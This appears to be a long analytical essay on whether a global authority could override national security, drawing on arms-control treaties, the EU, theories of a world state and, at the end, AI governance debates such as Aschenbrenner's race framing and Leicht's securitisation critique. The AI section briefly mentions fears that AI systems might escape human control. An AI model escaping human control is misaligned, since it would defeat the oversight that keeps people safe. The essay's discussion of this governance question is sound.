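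If the government comes to believe that the weapon may be its only protection against conquest, and values it at 100, cheating becomes worth 100 − 140*d*. Obeying is then better only if inspectors have more than about a 71% chance of catching a violation. In general, the chance of detection must exceed the gain from undetected cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the cost of being caught. The table shows how punishment and reassurance would change the result.

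| Policy | Gain from cheating | Cost of getting caught | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| Punishment ten times as heavy | 100 | 400 | 20% |
| Reassurance that removes most of the fear | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| Reassurance and double the punishment | 30 | 80 | 27% |

Whether inspectors can reach 71% depends on the weapon and on how long it takes to build. A reactor is hard to hide, but a germ laboratory can look like any other laboratory. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a secret programme each year, they have a 67% chance of finding it within five years, but only a 36% chance if the government finishes in two.

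Heavier punishment is less promising than it appears in the table. A government that expects to lose a war may not care much about losing trade, so an attack might be the only threat that carries a penalty of 400. But that threat could convince the government that it needs the weapon even more, which would raise the gain from cheating along with the penalty. Reassurance, such as an alliance, a troop withdrawal or inspections of the rival's bases, reduces the temptation to cheat, but it does not restrain a government that wants the weapon for conquest.

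The example assumes that a government caught cheating loses the weapon. If it can keep the weapon, it still gets 100 − 40 = 60, so cheating leaves it better off however good the inspectors are. North Korea is in roughly this position, because it has suffered heavy sanctions and still has its bombs. Inspectors are useful against such a state only if somebody can stop the programme after they find it. The example also leaves out open withdrawal, which involves no secret to detect.

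The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats a government as a single person adding up gains and losses. But a secret programme needs scientists, accountants and soldiers, and some of them may refuse to break the law or may tell a journalist. Governments also obey many treaties because their own courts and ministries have made compliance routine.

### The ozone treaty's majority rule

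The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987, shows how a treaty can bind states to decisions they did not support. Its members can speed up or deepen the required cuts in any chemical the treaty already lists. They must first seek consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing countries voting and the other countries voting. The new limits normally take effect six months after members receive official notice of them, and they bind every member without further ratification. A government that rejects them must give a year's notice and leave the whole treaty.

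The members soon went beyond the original halving of CFCs. In 1990 they agreed that industrial countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. They reached these decisions by consensus, but governments that might have held out knew that the others could outvote them. The procedure does not cover new chemicals, which require an amendment that each government must ratify separately.

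Trade measures gave governments a reason to join. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and later had to stop exporting to them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. Developing countries also received extra time to comply and, from 1990, money from a special fund.

Cheating has occurred, but scientists can detect it by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell. States continued to consent because substitutes were available, staying out was expensive and poorer countries had help. No state needed CFCs to survive, so the treaty shows that majority decisions can work, but not against a government that fears invasion.

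### Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, comes closer to national defence. It bans chemical weapons completely, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit military sites and ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

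The convention also lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse, but it can keep inspectors from seeing secret equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. No single government can therefore block an inspection in the way that a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution. But no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

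States have stayed in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because the strongest armies had little use for chemical weapons. Gas is hard to control on a battlefield, and the United States and Russia kept their nuclear arsenals. Members also restrict sales of certain chemicals to countries outside the convention, which gave chemical companies a reason to support it. Even so, a member can leave on 90 days' notice if it decides that its supreme interests are in danger.

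Syria's government believed that its survival was at stake when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The country was in a civil war, and the United States had threatened air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it kept some capability secret and went on using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017.

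In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the international investigation into who was responsible for such attacks. No member of the OPCW has a veto, and in June 2018 the members voted 82 to 24 to have the organisation identify attackers. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Bashar al-Assad's government stayed in power until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. As in the compliance example, detection was not enough. The convention removed most of Syria's declared stockpile, but the penalties for what remained were too small to deter a government fighting to survive.

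### What the European Union has pooled

The European Union has gone further than any other international organisation in taking decisions away from individual governments. Ministers can pass many laws if 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the population, agree. National courts must apply EU law even when it conflicts with national law, and the EU's highest court can fine governments that disobey.

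The project began in 1950, when the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel production under a common authority so that neither country could easily arm itself for another war. Unlike the similar American proposal of 1946 for international ownership of uranium, the plan succeeded. West Germany wanted to be accepted again as a respectable country, France wanted reliable access to German coal, and American troops protected both from the Soviet Union.

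The same governments failed when they tried to pool their armies. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in 1952, but the French parliament refused to ratify it two years later. In 1957 they created Euratom, an organisation for nuclear energy. Euratom legally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian industries, much as the American planners of 1946 had intended. But its treaty exempts material meant for defence, and France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

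The EU's current treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility" of each member state, and decisions with military implications generally require unanimity. Members have continued to accept the EU's other powers because they get access to a large market, their citizens elect a parliament that shares in making the laws, and a court applies the rules to large and small countries alike.

Even a weaker security claim has strained this system. In September 2015 ministers voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states, although the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it. Hungary then accepted nobody, nor did Poland, where a new government had taken office, and the Czech Republic took twelve people. They argued that they were responsible for their own internal security. The court rejected this argument in April 2020, more than two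 years after the scheme had ended. If countries with so much to gain from membership could ignore a majority over asylum, a world body would find it much harder to overrule states on defence.

### Can consent cover decisions nobody has made yet?

Supporters of a global authority can reply that a state does not have to consent to each decision if it agrees in advance to a procedure and accepts the results. UN members did this when they agreed that their Charter duties would override their other treaties. Governments that joined the NPT also agreed in advance that after 25 years a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely, and this bound all of them, including those that would have preferred a shorter extension.

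This is a good answer to the legal part of the objection, but it is less convincing when the power is so broad that nobody can foresee how the body will use it. A government has a fair idea of its duties if it accepts majority decisions on a list of chemicals, but not if it accepts any decision about human survival. Advance consent therefore suits an authority with limited subjects and remedies. Even then, it does not guarantee that a frightened government will keep its word. The 1995 decision made the NPT permanent but kept the right to withdraw, and North Korea used that right eight years later.

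### Can authority grow in stages?

States might accept a weak authority first and strengthen it as they learn to trust it. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this usually happens with technology. When a technology is new, governments are uncertain about its risks and benefits, so they disagree about how valuable rules would be. The few countries that hold most of the knowledge and equipment prefer loose rules, because they receive most of the benefits while other countries bear some of the risks. Early agreements are therefore usually declarations or guidelines.

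Synthetic biology, the design or re-engineering of living things, is one of Rabitz's two cases. A few industrial countries and China dominate the research. Poorer countries want access to the technology or protection from its dangers, while the United States has opposed rules that would burden its companies. Governments have discussed synthetic biology under treaties on biological weapons and biodiversity, but have mostly produced non-binding decisions that repeat existing commitments. Rabitz expects similar difficulties with artificial intelligence, for which several groups have already drafted treaties.

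Agreement should become easier over time, as uncertainty falls and more countries acquire the technology. But by then the technology is entrenched, as in the Collingridge dilemma, and Rabitz thinks later treaties tend to make the early rules binding without changing much of their content.

Rabitz uses nuclear power as the example for this stage. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments quickly agreed on two treaties about reporting accidents and helping the victims, but neither dealt with prevention. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety turned existing technical guidance into law, with weak rules on reporting and compliance. Rabitz argues that states could have agreed on much stronger oversight if the industry had been less entrenched. Nobody can observe what would have happened in that case, and two cases are too few to show how common the pattern is.

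The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Manufacturers had been using CFCs for more than fifty years by 1987, so Rabitz's theory would predict only modest changes. But companies had substitutes, and the treaty included a procedure for tightening its limits. Rabitz allows for such differences between technologies and between institutions.

The founders of a global authority should therefore put the means of strengthening it into the original treaty, because they may not get another chance. The NPT is hard to strengthen because an amendment needs the approval of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and binds only the countries that ratify it, and the treaty's review conferences work by consensus. At the May 2026 conference, diplomats from 130 states failed to agree on a final document, the third such failure in a row. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*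 (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its nuclear sites.

### Can exit be made slow and costly?

A longer notice period gives other governments time to negotiate and lets a panic pass. Three months' notice had modest success when North Korea first announced its withdrawal, because talks during that time persuaded it to stay for almost ten more years. The treaty could also require a state that leaves to return whatever it gained as a member. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to demand it back from any buyer that leaves the NPT. It also affirmed that leaving does not excuse earlier violations.

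But the landmine treaty shows how a strict exit rule can backfire. Because a state cannot leave during a war, a government that expects war has a reason to leave before it starts. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left while they were at peace. Ukraine had not left before its war began, so it could no longer do so legally, but it set the treaty aside anyway.

Some treaties do not allow members to withdraw. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no withdrawal clause. The UN committee that oversees the covenant concluded that members cannot leave, so North Korea is still legally bound by it. Even so, in 2014 a UN inquiry found that its government was committing crimes against humanity.

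A treaty that is hard to leave may also attract fewer members. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT even though it has an exit clause, and all three have nuclear weapons. Without the clause, more governments would probably have stayed out. The founders of a global authority would have to choose between wide membership and firm commitments, even though protection against a threat that any one country can create requires both.

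### Can membership offer enough in return?

If an authority cannot prevent states from leaving, it can try to make staying worthwhile. The NPT offers its members help with peaceful nuclear technology. Rabitz also suggests that states could trade concessions on unrelated subjects, for example by accepting limits on a technology in return for better access to markets, though this complicates the bargaining.

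Such benefits work only if outsiders cannot get them. India tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 and never joined the NPT, but in 2008 the main exporting countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. The exporters had good commercial and diplomatic reasons, but their decision showed that a country could develop nuclear weapons and still receive one of the main benefits meant for states that had agreed not to.

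A government that fears for its survival needs protection, not just cheap electricity, in return for giving up nuclear weapons. West Germany and South Korea gave up the option of nuclear weapons while the United States promised to defend them and kept troops on their territory. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, for which Moscow held the launch codes. Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none of them promised to fight for Ukraine. Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

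An authority could offer small states this kind of protection if the great powers agreed to provide it. The great powers have no stronger ally to turn to. They would have to rely on their rivals' restraint, with inspectors to confirm it and enough warning to respond if a rival cheated. Under such a treaty, a great power could accept limits on its most dangerous weapons for decades, but it would probably stop obeying if it believed the limits would make it lose a war.

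## Could a global authority arise without a treaty?

A global authority may need a foundation other than every state's consent if great powers will obey a treaty only until they expect to lose a war. A few great powers could agree on an authority and make other countries accept it, one dominant state could impose it, or a world state could form gradually over generations. An existing body could also take new powers in a crisis, as the Security Council did after September 2001.

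After Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and many other prominent Americans wanted a world state immediately, because they believed nothing else could prevent a third world war. The campaign had largely faded by the 1950s. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), the international relations scholar Campbell Craig describes the idea's revival after the Cold War. Dangers such as climate change harm everyone, but each government would rather leave it to others to stop them. Nuclear war also remains possible as long as sovereign states have nuclear weapons. Supporters of "global governance" hope that stronger versions of existing institutions will be enough, but supporters of a world state think no such arrangement will last unless it can stop a great power from going to war.

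### Agreement among the great powers

In this route, the leading powers must first fear a shared danger more than they fear each other. They then decide who will run the authority and in what order they will give up their own most dangerous weapons. Once the rules work among them, they withhold trade, technology or protection to press everyone else to comply.

Governments have already done something like the last step. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven exporters of nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met privately in London and agreed on common conditions for their sales. They gave up some sales but did not have to give up any of their weapons. The conditions were not a treaty and the buyers had no vote, but a country that wanted a reactor had few other suppliers.

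Such pressure can fail even when the great powers agree. Between 2006 and 2017 all five permanent members of the Security Council repeatedly voted for sanctions on North Korea, but it kept building nuclear weapons. The great powers' agreement broke down before North Korea gave up its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

The route is more likely to fail earlier, when the powers have to decide who will be in charge. Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that this problem helped defeat the atomic negotiations of 1946. Only the United States could have staffed the inspectorate and supplied the troops to punish a violator, so Stalin expected the plan to put the Americans in control. American military chiefs thought that even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating was not enough. Around 1960 the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau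 concluded that only a world state could reliably prevent nuclear war, but he also thought the superpowers would have to settle their contest for power before they could disarm.

Craig still thinks the nuclear powers must compromise before a nuclear war, because too few people might survive one to act on its lesson. He expects their common danger to motivate them. But they already shared that danger in 1960, and Craig does not explain which concession a government could safely make first.

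### Enforcement by one dominant state

A dominant state would not need its rivals' agreement to create a global authority. It would have to gain a military lead they could not match, make them choose between joining its order and facing defeat, and disarm them. It would then have to govern well enough that they stopped trying to escape its rule.

In the late 1940s the United States seemed to have the necessary lead. The American writer James Burnham wanted it to destroy the Soviet Union while only the Americans had the bomb, and then form a world government (Deudney 2024, *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*). According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell also once argued that war on the Soviet Union was the only way to achieve a world government.

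Such a lead is much harder to gain over a rival with nuclear missiles. Suppose the rival has 300 warheads and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one before launch. If those chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 5% chance of destroying all 300, and on average three will survive. Missile defences might stop those three, but a president who relied on them would risk losing several cities. Craig calls this strategy, known as nuclear primacy, the most logical way to create an American-led world order, but warns that it runs tremendous risks of nuclear war.

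Military victory would not be enough to create a global authority either. American-led forces took Baghdad within three weeks in 2003, then spent years fighting insurgents in a country with less than half of one per cent of the world's population. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* treats Iraq as the main evidence against a world run by the United States, because people resist invaders, however superior the invaders think their own institutions are.

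### Wendt's five stages

The political scientist Alexander Wendt thinks a world state will form whether or not anyone plans it. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years, though his argument does not depend on the date. He defines a world state as an organisation with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. His explanation is teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end towards which it develops. For example, a puppy will become a dog without intending to, unless disease or death interrupts its growth.

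Wendt thinks two forces drive the process. The first is a desire for recognition, an idea he takes from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. People and states want others to accept that they have rights, and will eventually fight if this recognition is denied. The second is military competition, which makes weapons more destructive and so makes war a more harmful way to seek recognition. Weapons alone would not produce a world state, because rivals might prefer a nuclear stand-off to giving up their sovereignty. Wendt's argument therefore depends on recognition changing how states see themselves. Once two states accept each other's rights, they begin to form a common identity.

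In the first stage, a system of states, no state recognises that the others have any rights. A strong state may conquer a weak one, but its new subjects will try to break away. Equally strong states exhaust each other until they agree to coexist, which is roughly how Wendt interprets the Peace of Westphalia of 1648.

They then form a society of states, which recognise each other's sovereignty and no longer try to conquer one another. But they still fight limited wars, in which their citizens die. As weapons improve and wars become more destructive, citizens press their leaders to settle disputes without fighting.

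The third stage is a world society, in which states settle disputes peacefully and recognise foreigners as individuals with rights. But no state has to help another, so if a revolution brings an aggressive government to power in one state, its neighbours could be defenceless. States that value peaceful borders therefore have a reason to defend each other.

This leads to the fourth stage, collective security, in which every state treats an attack on one as an attack on all. But each state remains sovereign, so it can leave, rearm and decide that some foreigners no longer have a right to live. Wendt thinks recognition is insecure as long as it depends on goodwill.

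In the fifth stage, states give a common authority the final decision about organised violence. They could keep their own cultures, economies and even armies, as long as the authority could command a collective response. Wendt suggests that a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify. The process can skip stages or go backwards, but he expects it to resume.

Great powers have the least reason to take the last step, because they can protect themselves and do much as they like. Wendt replies that destructive weapons will spread to small states and groups, and that other states will unite to counterbalance the strongest. He argues that great powers will therefore find that refusing to share authority exposes them to growing threats.

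In a later talk, *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) connected this to Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. About 190 states now decide for themselves which foreigners they may kill in the name of national security. A world state would make that decision collective. Wendt had also come to think that his explanation needed a moral argument. Democracies hold that those who hold power should be accountable to the people they affect, but the Iraqis who suffered from the American invasion had no say in it.

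### Is a world state really inevitable?

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objected that very little except death is beyond human choice. Constructivists, including Wendt, argue that people create the rules of world politics through their beliefs and actions, so people should also be able to refuse a world state. Wendt had allowed for choice about how and how quickly a world state forms, but not about whether it forms. The theory is also hard to test, because it has no deadline and treats every reversal as temporary.

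Wendt cites an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But much of this consolidation came from conquest, which is now far more dangerous. The number of states also rose sharply after 1945 as colonies became independent. Wendt sees this as progress, because peoples must gain recognition before they can freely join something larger. That may be so, but then both a fall and a rise in the number of states count in favour of the theory.

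Two other trends Wendt mentioned in 2015 have since looked weaker. He thought great powers were increasingly asking the UN to authorise their use of force, but the United States did not obtain such authorisation before its operations against Venezuela and Iran in 2026. He also expected the European Union to integrate further, even in defence, but Britain left it in 2020. These events do not refute a theory about change over centuries, but they give little reason to rely on it.

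In *Global State Formation in the 21st Century*, the sociologist Martin Shaw (2015) recalls arguing in a 2000 book that the American-led group of Western states, together with the international institutions it largely dominated, formed the beginnings of a global state. He stressed that this development was highly contradictory. The American departure from the WHO in 2026 shows how easily the group's leading member can leave an international institution.

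The most serious objection to inevitability is that a nuclear war might destroy civilisation before it completes Wendt's fifth stage.

### Deudney's union of mutual restraint

Daniel Deudney thinks people have good reason to replace the present system but may fail to. States once protected their people by controlling territory, because an invader usually had to defeat a state's army before destroying its cities. Now a ballistic missile can reach almost any city in less than an hour. Deudney compares states before the bomb to billiard balls, which can collide without breaking, and states in the nuclear age to eggs. Even a successful attacker could starve in a nuclear winter.

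Supporters of deterrence reply that a state can still protect its people by making an attack suicidal. Deudney answers that accidents and crises, especially the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, show how much the world has relied on luck. Nuclear material could also reach terrorists, whom the threat of retaliation might not deter.

Most early thinkers who shared this diagnosis wanted a world state, but they could not find checks strong enough to keep it from becoming a tyranny. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney argues that security requires avoiding both anarchy and hierarchy, so he prefers a union in which states restrain one another, somewhat as the branches of a republic do. In the 2024 version of this proposal, no member could have nuclear weapons ready for use, and ideally the union itself would have almost no armed force. Deudney compares the union to an egg carton, which keeps fragile things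 apart, rather than to a bigger billiard ball.

Members would first make a complete inventory of the plutonium and enriched uranium that bombs require, and stop producing more plutonium. They would then dismantle their deployed weapons but keep the means to rebuild some of them at isolated, heavily defended sites, which the other members would monitor. Rebuilding would take time, which officials could use to correct a mistake or end a crisis. Using the weapons would require the agreement of more than one authority, and leaders who broke the rules could face criminal charges. Deudney suggests that those responsible might also periodically watch a nuclear explosion from the closest safe distance, so that nobody forgot what the weapons do.

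Craig objected that Russia and China would reject the liberal order led by the United States that Deudney seemed to want in earlier versions of this plan. Craig also argued that because warheads are small and easy to hide, the body responsible for finding them would need strong powers after all. The 2024 design partly resolves these objections, because the union would have no arsenal for Americans or anyone else to control, and members could rearm if one of them cheated. But in a crisis, each government might fear that its rival had already started rebuilding, and race to finish first. The union would also grow out of arms control agreements and allow members to withdraw, so it would have the same weakness as treaties.

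### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Building an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the method secret for long or confiscated all the glass.

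The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and no global body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People and governments also have varied motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly as a result. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or world economic output falling by more than half for over a decade.

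The protection needed would depend on the invention. If individuals could make the weapon, states would need far better preventive policing. If one person in ten million would use it, a world of 8 billion people would have 800 attackers, and police who stopped 99% of them would still miss eight. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers respond. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output.

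If the weapon instead gave an advantage to the state that struck first, policing individuals would not help, and governments would need a global institution that could ban the weapon and inspect for it. Some inventions would require both policing and a global institution. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone, so the institution would have to compel that country to do so.

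Bostrom claims that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but not that it is true. He thinks the hypothesis gives considerable reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but he does not judge overall whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. The argument supports only the power to prevent catastrophes, and he recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories. He also notes that, as far as this argument goes, one superpower able to impose a solution in an emergency would be enough in theory. The argument therefore does not favour a legitimate authority over a dominant state.

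Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball might leave too little time to respond. Surveillance on this scale would take years to build, but Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days. Building the system early and leaving it switched off would save time, but whoever later took power could turn it on.

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Robin Hanson questions the related belief that small groups can do more and more damage, because he has seen no data series showing such a trend. He also worries that planning around extreme cases leads to bad policy. His first point does not refute the hypothesis, since past data cannot rule out a sudden discovery. But if no data could count against the danger, officials could cite that danger to justify surveillance forever.

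### A bad government with no exit

In 1795, Immanuel Kant preferred a federation of separate states to a world state. *What's Wrong With a World State* (Burns, 2015) quotes his argument that "laws always lose in vigor what government gains in extent". He thought a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

A world government would also remove the protections that separate states provide, since people can now flee to another country or get help from one. About three million East Germans fled before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and Vietnam overthrew a murderous regime in Cambodia in 1979. Rebels against a world government would have no refuge and no foreign supporters. Bostrom adds that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try a better system.

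*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* replies that Kant wrote when war could not destroy humanity, so the alternative to a world state is now worse. It also cites Deudney's argument that a world government would have no foreign enemies, which rulers often use to justify conscription, censorship and heavy taxes. But a world government could always point to enemies at home, such as terrorists or secret bomb-makers, and could cite Bostrom's argument as a respectable reason to watch everyone.

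Wendt replies that the present system is already despotic towards foreigners, because states can kill them without answering to them. He thinks a despotic world state would be unstable, since its subjects would keep struggling for recognition. But he also accepts that unequal political orders have lasted a long time, and the eventual collapse of one would be little comfort to the people living under it.

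A federal or narrow design answers Kant's objection better. Wendt would limit the world state to organised violence, and Deudney would give his union almost no force of its own. Such limits also answer much of Burns's objection that people learn to govern themselves through national traditions and that better communications would not make humanity a community, since a body that only counted warheads could leave schools, religion and taxes to nations. The right to withdraw is harder to design, because it lets people leave a bad union but also lets a government leave to build a bomb.

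### War after the transition, and during it

A world state would end war between states partly by definition, because a war between a member's army and the central government would count as a rebellion. The United States, whose constitution is one of Deudney's models, had a civil war that killed roughly 700,000 people, more Americans than any of its foreign wars. Wendt's world state might face a similar danger because its members could keep their armies.

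Craig would have the world state take possession of all nuclear weapons so that rebels could not use them. This would make a civil war less dangerous to humanity, but only while the central government stayed united. Bostrom mentions in a note that the plotters of the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev at one point held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. Deudney's union would have no central arsenal to seize, but its members could rebuild their own arsenals.

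The transition could be more dangerous than either the old system or the new one. A government that expected to lose its weapons soon would have a reason to hide some or to attack while it still could. Wendt also acknowledges that belief in an inevitable world state could be used to justify war against those who refuse to join.

Small steps reduce this danger because no government has to surrender everything at once. Deudney suggests that countries without nuclear weapons could adopt parts of the system first and then press the nuclear powers to join. But a union without Russia or China would have to defend itself against them. Craig points out that it would then keep its own weapons, and world politics would look much as it does now.

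### Speed, consent, enforcement and abuse

| Route | Speed | Consent | Enforcement | Risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power agreement | Perhaps years, but only after rivalry eases | The great powers agree, and others have little choice | Strong against most small states, weak against the great powers | High, because the powers can exempt themselves |
| One dominant state | Fast if it wins, but rivals can deter it | Almost none | Strong until its subjects rebel | Highest, because no other state can check it |
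| Gradual world state | 100 to 200 years, on Wendt's guess | Broad in theory, though threats may push states to join | Weak until the last stage | Low at first, severe if the finished state becomes a tyranny |
| Deudney's union | Step by step, with no date | Members join freely and can leave | Members watch each other and can rearm | Lower risk of tyranny, higher risk of cheating |

The gradual route may be too slow. Even a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war would leave the world only about a 13% chance of avoiding one for 200 years. Dominance could be faster, but attempting it might start the war it was meant to prevent. Agreement among the great powers could work within decades without a war but would do badly on most tests of legitimacy, because the most powerful countries would write the rules for everyone else.

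The nuclear exporters reduced this problem by expanding their group from seven governments to 48, so some countries that once had to accept its rules now help to make them. India, whose nuclear test led to the group's creation, remains outside. The group decides by consensus, and China has opposed India's admission.

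## Could an AI authority override national security?

Governments are discussing new international rules for artificial intelligence (AI) more actively than for most other shared dangers. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister both called for countries to keep AI under human control. But the United States and China, which lead in AI, also see it as a source of military and economic power. An authority that could stop a dangerous AI project would have to overrule them on something each links to its national security.

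### Two accounts of the threat

Nathan Sears described two ways of seeing a danger, as a threat to everyone or as a contest with a rival, and people see AI in both ways. Some fear that AI systems might escape human control or help someone kill millions of people, whichever country built them. Others fear that a rival country will build the most powerful systems first, and Sears thought that this second fear had become dominant.

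Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for the second account in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027. It could then improve itself quickly and become superintelligent, or far more capable than any human. He expected the American government to take charge of the final stage, much as it had taken charge of building the atomic bomb.

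The essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner worried most that China or another adversary might steal an automated AI researcher just before AI began to improve very fast. The referent object (what is to be protected) is therefore mainly the United States, and sometimes the "free world".

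Such counts show which words a writer relies on, but not how the writer uses them. A critic of the AI race would also have to write "national security" many times. Aschenbrenner could describe a danger to everyone without using the word "humanity", and he gave a whole chapter to the problem of controlling superintelligence. The counts also don't show whether any official accepted his claim.

The measures he proposed are better evidence. He wanted the United States to protect its laboratories' secrets, stay ahead of China and use its lead to make superintelligence safe. It could then offer China a share of the benefits if China accepted limits. The plan includes humanity's safety but makes it depend on an American victory. Bernard Baruch's atomic plan followed a similar sequence, and China would have much the same reason to refuse as the Soviet Union had.

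Aschenbrenner's strongest point is that a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. A two-year lead could allow two years of careful testing, while a two-month lead leaves almost no time for it. But officials who have told the public that losing the race would be a national disaster may find it hard to give up any of their lead.

### Is the national security treatment a choice?

Leicht argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025) that governments did not have to treat AI as a national security matter. He used "securitisation" more narrowly than the Copenhagen School, to mean moving decisions about AI from companies and civilian officials to the security services. He saw this as a matter of degree. Governments build aircraft carriers entirely for defence, but they left the internet mostly to private companies despite its strategic importance.

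Leicht was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They proposed that great powers should deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. They treat superintelligence as a danger to everyone, but would leave each country's armed forces and spies to prevent it.

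According to Leicht, neither the United States nor China was treating AI mainly as a weapon in early 2025. American defence contracts for AI were small. When President Donald Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in computing for OpenAI, he spoke almost entirely about civilian uses. China's government supported its AI companies but controlled them far less directly than its main military suppliers.

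Leicht also saw commercial reasons for this. Nobody would have built an atomic bomb without government money, but investors were paying for AI because it produced things customers wanted. A government takeover might drive these investors away and end the competition that had put American companies ahead.

He suspected that predictions of a takeover were partly self-serving. Established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, and defence contractors would win more business. Some safety advocates may have thought that Republicans would regulate a strategic weapon more willingly than a commercial product. If enough people prepare for a takeover because they think it is inevitable, they help bring it about.

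Leicht feared that secrecy would then keep outside experts and voters from questioning decisions about AI. The change would also be hard to reverse, because agencies and contractors would want to keep their budgets. It could make AI more dangerous too, since rival armed forces might cut corners on safety.

Some of Leicht's evidence is now out of date. In November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that wars had become testing grounds for AI that helps choose targets, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But armies can use AI without controlling how companies develop it. Companies still build the leading American models, so Leicht was right that a government takeover was not inevitable. Even governments that leave AI development to companies can fear a rival's progress, and that fear is enough to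 make them resist international limits.

### What governments mean by "safety"

Besides rivalry, differences in meaning might also be an obstacle. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) argue that the European Union, the United States and China use the same words for different things. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act and President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. They then used software to link words that appeared together, within overlapping stretches of 15 words, more often than chance would predict. Each link is scored on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means the words always appear together.

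| Texts | Word most strongly linked to "safety" | Strength | How officials treat AI, according to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Health | 0.52 | A product that needs a certificate before sale |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | A system that engineers should make reliable |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | Infrastructure that must not disturb social order |

The Chinese word in the study, *anquan*, means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments could agree on a declaration about "AI safety" but still be unable to coordinate their rules, because they would be checking different things. An EU official might ask whether a chatbot's maker had completed the right tests, and a Chinese official might ask what the chatbot tells people about politics.

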